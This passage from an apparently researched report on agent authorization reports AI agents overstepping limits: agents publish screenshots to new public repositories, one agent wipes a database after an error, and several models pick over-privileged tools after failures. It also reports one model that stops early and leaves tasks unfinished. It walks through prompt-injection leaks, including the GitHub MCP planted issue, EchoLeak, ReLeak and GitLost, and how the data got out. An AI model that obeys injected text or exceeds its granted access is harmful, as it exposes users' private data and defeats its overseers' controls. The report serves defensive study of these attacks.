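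### Why every access check passed

The GitHub agent needed three permissions: to read issues in the public repository, to read the private repositories, and to write to the public repository. The test user had all three, the token covered them, and no policy forbade any of them, so GitHub was right to allow each request under the formula *E* = *U* ∩ *S* ∩ *P*.

The harm came from the agent writing in one place what it had read in another. The formula can't express a rule against that, because it determines only whether the agent may write to the public repository, whatever the source of the text.

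There was even less to check with Copilot. It read only mail and files that Ana could read, and no access rule applied to the last step, because her browser loaded the image without using her permissions. A read-only credential wouldn't have prevented the leak, since Copilot changed nothing in her account, and neither would a short token lifetime, since the leak took only one answer.

Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to act for it, much as the user at Tymshare did with Hardy's compiler. But delegation already applies Tymshare's first remedy, which was to open the file with only the user's authority. Here the sender of the email lacks authority, and the file service receives only a request from Ana's assistant to read Ana's files, with nothing to show that the sender is involved.

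### Three conditions for a leak

Like the Supabase demonstration, both leaks combined private data, strangers' text and a way to send information out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns that almost anything can serve as the way out, including an email, a web request, an image that loads automatically or a link the user clicks. Willison lists 14 products in which researchers had already found such attacks, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025. EchoLeak was therefore less new than its "first zero-click" label suggests, though most users would find it harder to avoid than an attack that needs a click.

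The attack fails if any one of the conditions is missing. The choice of credential can remove some of them, as in the following examples of tokens for the GitHub agent.

| Token for the session | Private repositories | Strangers' text | Way out through GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| All repositories, read and write | yes | yes | yes |
| Public repository only, read and write | no | yes | yes |
| All repositories, read-only | yes | yes | no |
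| Private repositories only, read and write | yes | possibly | no |

The test user asked the agent to look at the public repository's issues, so a token for that repository alone would have been enough. The agent would still have read the planted issue, and might have damaged the Pacman code, but it would have had no private data to publish. In *GitHub MCP exploited*, a Hacker News discussion of the demonstration, losvedir points out that GitHub users can already create a fine-grained token for a single repository.

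With the read-only token, the agent can compare public and private code but can't fix anything. The token stops the agent from leaking data through GitHub, but not through a web browser or a mail tool.

Credentials are least useful for keeping strangers' text away from an agent. Anyone can read a public issue without a token, and a private repository may contain a customer's bug report that a colleague pasted in. For Copilot, it is almost impossible to prevent this exposure with a credential, because a mail assistant has to read mail and anyone can send Ana an email.

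A user can also split the work between two sessions, one that handles strangers' issues with the narrow token and another that works on private code without access to anything public. The sessions must not share memory, or private data could reach the one that handles strangers' issues. Splitting the work is awkward for someone whose public library and private application depend on each other, since the agent often needs to see both to find a bug.

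#### Leaks without an attacker

Agents have also published private data with no outsider involved. In *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, Markovic (September 2026) reported that coding agents had exposed internal images, including billing records, from more than 300 organisations. Unlike EchoLeak and Invariant Labs' demonstration, this was a real exposure.

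Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that developers had asked their agents for before-and-after pictures of a change. GitHub's command-line program could add text to a pull request but couldn't attach an image, so the agents created public repositories, uploaded the screenshots there and linked to them. Glow, the security company that found the images, reproduced the behaviour in a lab.

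A developer is normally allowed to create a public repository, so delegated identity wouldn't have prevented this. A token that could write only to the company's existing repositories would have prevented it, as long as the agent couldn't also use the developer's own login. According to Glow's figures, 93% of the cases were in repositories under employees' personal usernames, where a company that monitors only its own GitHub organisation wouldn't find them.

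### Closing one way out at a time

Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed these flaws promptly by blocking the route through which data leaked, without changing the agent's access to private data or to text written by strangers. The history of Copilot since EchoLeak suggests that such fixes don't last.

In June, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a way to steal emails, meeting details, files and login codes through Copilot's Enterprise Search if the victim clicked one link. The link contained the instructions, so keeping outsiders' emails away from Copilot would not have stopped the attack. It led to a genuine Microsoft domain, which made it hard for phishing filters to spot. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although its score on the standard severity scale was lower than EchoLeak's. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*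 covered CoSnitch, another chain of flaws that Varonis found, which also let attackers plant instructions in Copilot's persistent memory. Microsoft patched it on its servers.

On 3 December 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, now at the network security company Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak, one year later. Each begins with an email that stays in the inbox until the user asks Copilot something. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. In one attack, a documented block on outbound traffic from Copilot's sandbox failed. Microsoft fixed the three paths on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

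Cato knows of no real attack that used them. But *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the Cato team's complaint that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products, so it has an interest in saying this, but its team did use images to extract data in both years, even though Microsoft had spent months closing that route in 2025.

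### One user's data or everyone's

Defenders of delegation can reply that it still limits the damage. If an attacker's email reaches Ana's assistant, the assistant can disclose only what Ana can read, which doesn't include the salary list. If it ran on a service account, one email to any user could expose everything the account can access. The Supabase demonstration was a leak of this kind, because the agent's role was exempt from the database's row-level rules.

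GitHub had a similar case in 2026. Levi's *GitLost* describes a flaw that the security company Noma found in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents automatically on events in a repository. An attacker could file an issue in an organisation's public repository and get back data from its private ones. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) adds that the vulnerable agents had read access across the whole organisation and posted the data as public comments. Nobody has confirmed a real attack. The planted issue worked much as in Invariant Labs' demonstration, but the agent could read a whole organisation's private repositories rather than one user's.

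The reply is right about a single email to a typical employee. It is weaker when the attacker can choose the recipient, since a finance director or an administrator can read far more than Ana. An attacker can also write to everyone. If the emails succeed with a group of employees *G*, the attacker can reach at most

⋃ (*U*ᵢ ∩ *S* ∩ *P*), for every employee *i* in *G*.

As *G* grows, this approaches what a service account would have exposed. According to GCVE (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA judged that attackers could automate EchoLeak, and sending a thousand emails takes little more effort than sending one. Delegation still slows the theft, because each recipient has to ask Copilot a question that brings up the email, and each answer leaks only part of what that person can read. A thousand copies of a strange email also give the company more chances to notice.

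### Excessive sharing

Delegation also protects less when employees can read more than they need. Company files tend to become more widely shared over time. Somebody opens a folder to all staff for one project and never closes it, or saves the salary list where everyone can read it. This often goes unnoticed because Ana has no reason to look there. But Copilot searches everything she is allowed to open, so it can include the salary list in an answer.

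Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, each with 500 documents of their own, plus 2,000 documents that everyone can read, for a total of 502,000. An attacker who takes over Ana's assistant can reach 2,500 of them, or 0.5%. If employees have carelessly left half of their own documents open to all staff, the attacker can reach 252,250, about half of the total, with the same token and scopes. In the worst case, where everyone can read everything, delegation gives no more protection than a service account.

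OAuth can't correct this, because the excess is in *U*, and the authorization server accepts *U* as correct. Someone has to review the permissions on the files themselves. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) recommends such a review in response to SearchLeak. Ravia believes that no administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak, but tidier permissions would have exposed less data to it. A company can also use the policy *P* to keep an assistant out of sensitive folders, even for employees who may open those folders themselves, though personnel staff would then have to look up salaries without the assistant's help.

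### Controls on data flow

A data-flow control checks where information came from and where the agent is about to send it. Surapani and colleagues describe this as keeping two records, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where each piece of content came from. The system would check both at each tool call, so a valid token wouldn't be enough for a call prompted by a stranger's text.

In the simplest form, software outside the model labels the session according to what the agent has read. For the GitHub agent, it could work as follows:

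1. The agent reads the issue, and the software labels the session "strangers' text".
2. The agent reads a private repository, and the software adds the label "private".
3. The agent tries to open a pull request in the public repository. The software refuses, because a session with both labels may not write anywhere public.

The software would allow the pull request in a fresh session that had read only the public repository. A token grants the same permissions whatever the agent has read, so it can't be used to make this distinction.

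Invariant Labs recommends a cruder rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. Its sample policy blocks any call that names a different repository from earlier calls. This would have stopped the demonstration when the agent turned to the private repositories. Invariant Labs, which sells the product that enforces the rule, argues that ordinary token permissions are too rigid. For this task, though, a token for one repository would have had the same effect, and GitHub itself would have enforced it. The session rule is more useful to someone who often switches repositories and doesn't want to create a token for each. It needs extra care with tools that search many repositories at once, because those calls don't name a single repository to compare.

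Labels can become too broad to be useful. Any sentence a language model writes may contain something from any source it has read, so the software has to apply every source's label to all of the output. Nearly every Copilot answer could draw on both outsiders' emails and internal files, so a strict rule would stop Copilot from sending anything out, including the supplier reply Ana asked for. Somebody has to make exceptions, by writing release rules in advance or approving individual calls. Zhou and Zhang note that these systems also depend on accurate labels and correct information about where data came from.

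Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping outside content separate from internal documents. They report that Microsoft's patches added options to stop Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts, which makes the assistant safer but gives it less information to work with. They also propose marking outside text with tags and instructing the model never to follow commands inside them. This is weaker because, like Supabase's warnings around query results, it relies on the model to obey. The list of approved image domains that EchoLeak bypassed was also a data-flow control, and the browser enforced it. It failed because Microsoft had approved a domain without accounting for a service there that would forward requests to any address.

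Some controls check outgoing data for particular kinds of information. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning MCP tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This should catch an agent that pastes a recognisable key into a public issue. It would have missed the salary and the moving plans in Invariant Labs' demonstration, because they look like any other text. Heaton points out that ordinary secret scanners don't scan images either, so they would not have caught the screenshots of billing records.

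## Experiments with permissions fitted to the task

A token limited to one public repository would have prevented the GitHub leak, but the user would have had to know in advance that the task needed nothing else. Researchers have tried to automate the choice of permissions. Some derive the exact calls a task requires, and others look for the narrowest scopes that cover it.

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object to scopes altogether, because a scope authorises a kind of action while a user asks for a particular one. If Ana asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, her bank can ask her only whether the agent may make transfers. If she agrees, the token covers transfers of any amount to any recipient.

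### Why finer scopes fall short

A bank could define narrower scopes, such as transfers of up to $500. But with 50 recipients and 20 ranges of amounts, the transfer tool alone would need 1,000 scopes, and none would specify exactly $100.

The Rich Authorization Requests standard (RFC 9396) lets an application ask the user to approve specific values, which covers the transfer to Bob. But according to Sharma and colleagues, each call then needs its own approval, which brings back consent fatigue. The values must also be known when the user approves. If Ana asks her agent to pay a quarter of her credit card balance, the amount isn't known until the agent looks up the balance.

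A limit can help where an exact value isn't available. Sharma and colleagues reply that under a $500 limit, an agent can pay $499 when the user asked for $100. The harm from overpaying depends on the recipient. If the permission allows payments only to Ana's credit card company, a misled agent can at worst overpay her bill. The refund service described earlier works this way, but it covers only the requests its developer foresaw.

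### How PAuth checks a payment

Sharma and colleagues built PAuth, a system in which each service works out from the user's request which calls it should receive. Their main example involves a Citi credit card and a Chase bank account. Suppose Ana asks her agent to pay a quarter of her card balance from the bank account if the balance is over $1,000.

1. Ana signs the text of her request, so the agent can't change it. Citi and Chase each receive a copy.
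2. At each company, a language model translates the request into a short program that uses both companies' tools. This model has no access to web pages or other outside content that could contain injected instructions.
3. Ordinary software extracts the parts of the program that determine each call to that company. The result is called a *slice*. With names in place of account numbers, Chase's slice is roughly:

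```text
let balance = Citi.getBalance("Ana")
assert balance > 1000
Chase.transfer("Ana", "Citi", balance / 4)
```

4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed *envelope*, which records the number and the call that produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, puts $1,200 into the slice and gets $300. The values match, so the payment goes through.

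The table shows how Chase would respond to other calls.

| Agent's call to Chase | Result |
|---|---|
| Pay Citi $301 | Chase asks Ana, because a quarter of $1,200 is $300 |
| Pay John $300 | Chase asks Ana, because the slice specifies Citi |
| Pay Citi $225, with a signed balance of $900 | Chase asks Ana, because the balance is not over $1,000 |
| Pay Citi $1,000, with a balance of $4,000 that the agent made up | Chase drops the call, because Citi did not sign the balance |

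The check works the same way whether the wrong value comes from a mistake, an injected instruction or malware. Chase's question to Ana also includes the amount and the recipient.

PAuth could have interrupted the GitHub leak. A request to look at the open issues in a public repository doesn't imply reading private repositories or opening a pull request, so GitHub would have asked the user about both. PAuth would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot leaked the data through an image URL, without calling a tool.

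### The test of PAuth

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks. Most came from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for studying prompt injection, which covers banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Five new shopping tasks involved payments that depended on a shop's prices. After running each task correctly, the researchers sent a total of 634 altered calls that changed an amount or recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and stopped to ask the user about all 634 altered calls.

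The researchers had to reword some of the tasks to get the perfect score. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 ran without a question to the user. The other 29 left out details or referred to a file or web page that contained them. One task was to update next month's rent payment, for example, and the reworded version gave the new amount, $1,200. An agent could reword the tasks itself and ask the user to confirm the result, but the user would then have to check details they had hoped to leave to the agent.

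The other perfect score mainly shows that a language model can translate clearly worded tasks. Once a service has the right program, ordinary software compares every value exactly and rejects any that was altered. GPT-4.1 translated all 100 tasks correctly, and two of the researchers checked every slice by hand. Three other models made no errors on the tasks they were given. A wrong translation would let an attack through only if it happened to contain the attacker's values, so it would usually cause an unnecessary question instead.

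The tasks were also fairly short. Forty-four needed at least three tool calls, and 26 needed at least five. PAuth's programs contain no loops, so the model has to write out each repetition. That doesn't suit a job such as merging duplicate customer records, where nobody knows at the start how many duplicates there are.

#### An unambiguous task and a careful user

PAuth assumes that the task is unambiguous. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem because OAuth grants too much even for a clear request. They are right about OAuth, but PAuth depends on clarity much more. At PocketOS, for example, the agent was trying to get past a credential mismatch, and no hosting company could have derived the correct calls from a request to fix one. Surapani and colleagues add that a manipulated prompt could produce a broader slice than the user intended.

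PAuth also assumes that the user reviews every task carefully before signing it. Suppose Ana asks her agent to pay a bill attached to an email. Chase can't derive the account number from her request, so the agent puts it in the task text, highlights it and asks her to confirm. If an injected instruction has given the agent a thief's account number, Ana may sign a task that contains it, and Chase will then allow the payment only to that account.

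PAuth also has difficulty with text that a model composes. A service can't predict the wording of a summary, so PAuth uses a placeholder that no actual text can match. If Ana asks her agent to email Ben a summary of a supplier's proposal, the mail service will have to ask her before sending it. PAuth is therefore better suited to payments and bookings than to correspondence.

#### Demands on the services

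Each participating service has to run a language model that it trusts. This costs little, between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average depending on the model, but each service pays separately.

In Sharma and colleagues' implementation, a proxy sends the full text of the user's request to every connected service, so a bank could receive a request that also mentions a medical appointment. They consider this unavoidable, since a service can't check a call against a task it hasn't received. They do limit the values that services receive from one another to those needed for the check.

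The check compares a call's values with the slice, but the paper doesn't describe counting how often the agent makes the call. Sharma and colleagues leave it to the services to stop an agent from replaying an authorised call in another session. A bank would probably also want its own protection against duplicate payments, such as the refund service's unique request IDs.

### Computing the narrowest scopes for a plan

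MiniScope (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), one of the intermediaries described earlier, works with the scopes services already have. The agent submits a list of the calls it plans to make, and MiniScope works out the narrowest scopes that permit them all. If the user hasn't already granted these scopes, MiniScope asks the user for them.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the best result. Suppose a task needs to list Ana's calendars and read her events, and the service offers these scopes:

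| Scope | Calls it permits |
|---|---|
| `calendars` | list calendars, rename calendars |
| `events` | read events, edit events |
| `overview` | list calendars, read events, read settings |

The narrowest scope is `calendars` for the first call and `events` for the second. Together, these scopes permit four calls, two of which make changes. The `overview` scope also covers the task, but it permits only three calls, none of which makes changes.

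MiniScope therefore considers the whole plan at once. Let *m*(*s*) be the number of calls that scope *s* permits, and let *x*(*s*) be 1 if the program selects that scope and 0 otherwise. The program minimises

∑ *m*(*s*) *x*(*s*),

on the condition that at least one selected scope permits each call in the plan. This matters in practice, since 24 of the 37 calls in Google Calendar's API can be authorised by more than one route through its scopes.

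Zhu and colleagues compared this method with asking a language model to choose the scopes, using artificial requests for ten real applications. Three proprietary models, including GPT-5, found the minimum scopes 70–83% of the time, and two open models did so 20–34% of the time. Newer models would presumably do better, but conventional software is also faster. For tasks across several applications, MiniScope increased the average time from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds, while having GPT-5 choose the scopes increased it to 20.5 seconds.

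By the same calculation, six of the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services had excessive permissions. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, was advertised as only reading emails but requested permission to change and delete them. Its scopes permitted 50 of Gmail's API calls, when 32 would have been enough.

#### Prompts and remaining access

MiniScope's permission prompts resemble those on a phone. The user can allow a scope once, for the session or always, or refuse it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete the email after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope requests full access to Gmail. The user can see that a reply shouldn't need this and refuse, but in the example the refusal also stops the reply.

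The researchers simulated three months of Gmail requests to estimate how often users would see prompts. MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the simulated user's habits. One simulated user, a language model instructed to be careful, saw a quarter as many prompts with MiniScope as with a system that asked about each type of call. Real users may behave differently.

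A misled agent can still do anything the granted scopes allow. Zhu and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within those scopes from their guarantees, including the transfer to the wrong recipient that PAuth was designed to catch.

### When no set of permissions is the smallest

MiniScope always returns an answer, but *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) shows that more than one set of permissions may qualify as the least. Xu compares sets of scopes by the operations they permit. A set *F* is smaller than a set *G* only if *G* permits every operation that *F* permits and at least one more. A set that is sufficient for the task is minimal if no other sufficient set is smaller. Two minimal sets can each permit an operation that the other doesn't, so neither is smaller.

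For example, an agent that needs to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, can use either of these scopes:

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Operations permitted | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Operations that change something | 144 | 61 |

Xu infers which operations change something from their names and the type of web request, which may be why some are counted under a read-only scope. The `bigquery` scope gives access to less, but lets the agent do more damage to what it can access. Which scope is safer depends partly on the agent's other tools. If the agent can send email, the broad read access is more worrying, because an injected instruction could lead it to leak data from 27 services. If it can't send data out, the ability to change things is probably the greater danger.

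MiniScope's rule counts operations regardless of what they do. Applied to Xu's totals, it would select `bigquery`, which would let an agent that only needed to read make changes. A rule that counted the operations that make changes would select the other scope.

Xu looked for such cases in the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's office services, had more than one minimal set of permissions, depending on the type of access. In Google's APIs, 3.2% did. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so real agents may meet these cases more or less often.

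Microsoft's privilege ratings often don't help in choosing between permissions. For example, two permissions that are each minimal for managing certain access grants are both rated level 4, although one gives access to 355 endpoints (API addresses that accept requests) and the other to 11.

Language models are good at avoiding plainly excessive permissions but less consistent when choosing among minimal ones. Xu gave six models lists of minimal and larger permission sets, and the models picked a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. In 22.1%, however, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one. The measures were the operations permitted, the changes permitted, the services reached and any administrative access.

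Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request. This would suit an administrator setting up an agent for a department, but Ana is unlikely to know whether 286 operations in BigQuery are safer than 565 elsewhere. A service could remove the need to choose by adding a scope that covers only what the alternatives have in common. PAuth avoids the choice by authorising individual calls.

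Xu's results are more reassuring about how MCP accumulates scopes as a task proceeds. In artificial Google tasks with two to eight steps, an agent that took the narrowest option at each step ended up with a minimal set of scopes for the whole task at least 98.8% of the time. The agent would still keep each scope after the step that needed it.

### Matching scopes to the meaning of a request

MiniScope calculates permissions from the agent's plan and relies on the user to notice if that plan already contains an injected instruction. In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025), the authorization server instead compares the requested scopes with what the user originally asked for.

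A trusted proxy receives the user's request before the agent does and passes a copy to the authorization server. In the paper's example, a user asks for a list of the company's search services on Microsoft's cloud. The agent requests the scope for this and another for listing the company's subscriptions. An ordinary authorization server would grant both if the agent's registration allowed them. Under the new design, the server should grant only the first, because the user's request doesn't require the second.

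El Helou and colleagues at Cisco tried two ways of making this comparison. In the first, a language model describes the ideal tool for the task, and software finds the available tool whose description is closest in meaning. If this is the tool the agent requested, and the match is close enough, the server grants access. This method judges each tool in isolation, so it works poorly for tasks that need several tools. In the second, a language model directly judges whether each requested tool suits the task.

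The researchers also created ASTRA, a dataset that lists suitable and unsuitable scopes for each task. They found that matching scopes to tasks became less reliable as tasks needed more scopes. A matching error can give the agent too much access, or too little to finish the task. Granting too little is an easy mistake, because a request rarely mentions every step. For example, a user who asks for a meeting with Ben may not mention that the agent has to look up Ben's address.

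Even a correctly matched scope can allow more than the task requires. If Ana asks the agent to email Ben, the server can determine that the agent needs permission to send mail, but the resulting token will work for any recipient. Zhou and Zhang describe a later system, CAPMAS, that combines scope matching with Macaroons, a type of token that can be narrowed further as it is passed on.

Cisco's approach is still some way from general use. The dataset's web page, Outshift's *ASTRA*, offers software that controls access by tool, as a step towards controlling it by task. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from the open-source project that hosts this software, said in August that three parts of the approval process did not exist yet. IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), a draft from February, proposes tokens tied to specific tasks and purposes, but it is not a standard.

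### Whether agents choose the less powerful tool

An agent may have permission to use several tools that would all do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a test of which ones agents choose. Each of its 544 scenarios offers six simulated tools, three ordinary and three with more power than the task needs. For example, to change an employee's manager, an agent can use the personnel system's normal form or write directly to the database and skip the usual checks. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call works.

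The test measures how often an agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried all the ordinary ones. Among 11 models, the rate ranged from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Six models exceeded 30%.

Errors made agents much more likely to use powerful tools. GPT-5.2 began with one in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one in 13 more after a single ordinary tool failed, and in another 35 after two failed. The PocketOS agent reacted similarly to an error.

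Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce their use of powerful tools. For one Qwen model, it cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's use of these tools to 27.0%.

#### A rerun with privilege labels

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the test on eight models and found that the test's main measure can be misleading. The measure stops counting an agent's use of a powerful tool once the agent has tried each ordinary one, even though retrying an ordinary tool would work. Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on the original measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

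The researchers then added a label to each tool showing how much power it had. For most models, the labels mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. The labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least powerful tool and retry after errors. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios using only ordinary tools, up from 18.8%.

A low rate of powerful tool use can also mean that an agent gives up easily. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios without extra guidance. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Stopping this early would be annoying in daily use, but it would have saved the database at PocketOS.

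Newer models have replaced many of the models tested in both studies, so the rates may be out of date. In any case, neither labels nor training prevents an agent from using a tool it has access to. Parkinson and colleagues recommend using labels in addition to enforced permissions.

### Refusals, user effort and changes to services

Surapani and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and that a system must do more than stop attacks, which it could do by refusing every request. They suggest also measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users. The studies described here used different tasks, so the figures in the table can't be used to rank the methods.

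| Method | Legitimate work it may hold up | User effort | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAuth | none of 100 reworded tasks; 29 of 100 as originally worded | review each task, and answer a question when a call doesn't match | each service needs a language model and signed values, or a trusted proxy |
| MiniScope | calls outside the plan or the scopes the user has granted | confirm 18–60% of simulated Gmail requests | nothing at the services; the agent's calls go through an intermediary |
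| Task-to-scope matching | tasks whose necessary scopes the matcher misses | no extra approval in the basic design | the authorization server needs a language model, and requests go through a trusted proxy |
| Labels with an instruction | completion fell by 28 percentage points for one model and rose by 15 for another | none | someone has to label the tools; nothing is enforced |

MiniScope is the easiest of the enforced methods for a company to adopt, because it uses existing scopes and needs no cooperation from the services. But it can't set permissions more narrowly than those scopes allow. Railway's API, for example, had no scope for managing domains alone, so MiniScope could not have selected one for PocketOS.

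PAuth gives much tighter control, and its requirements seem most reasonable for actions such as bank transfers, where a mistake is expensive and the details are easy to state. Services can adopt it one at a time. For a service that hasn't, Sharma and colleagues suggest that a company run a trusted proxy to check each call and then make an ordinary OAuth request. The proxy would have to hold the user's broad OAuth tokens, so it would attract attackers, like the intermediaries described earlier.
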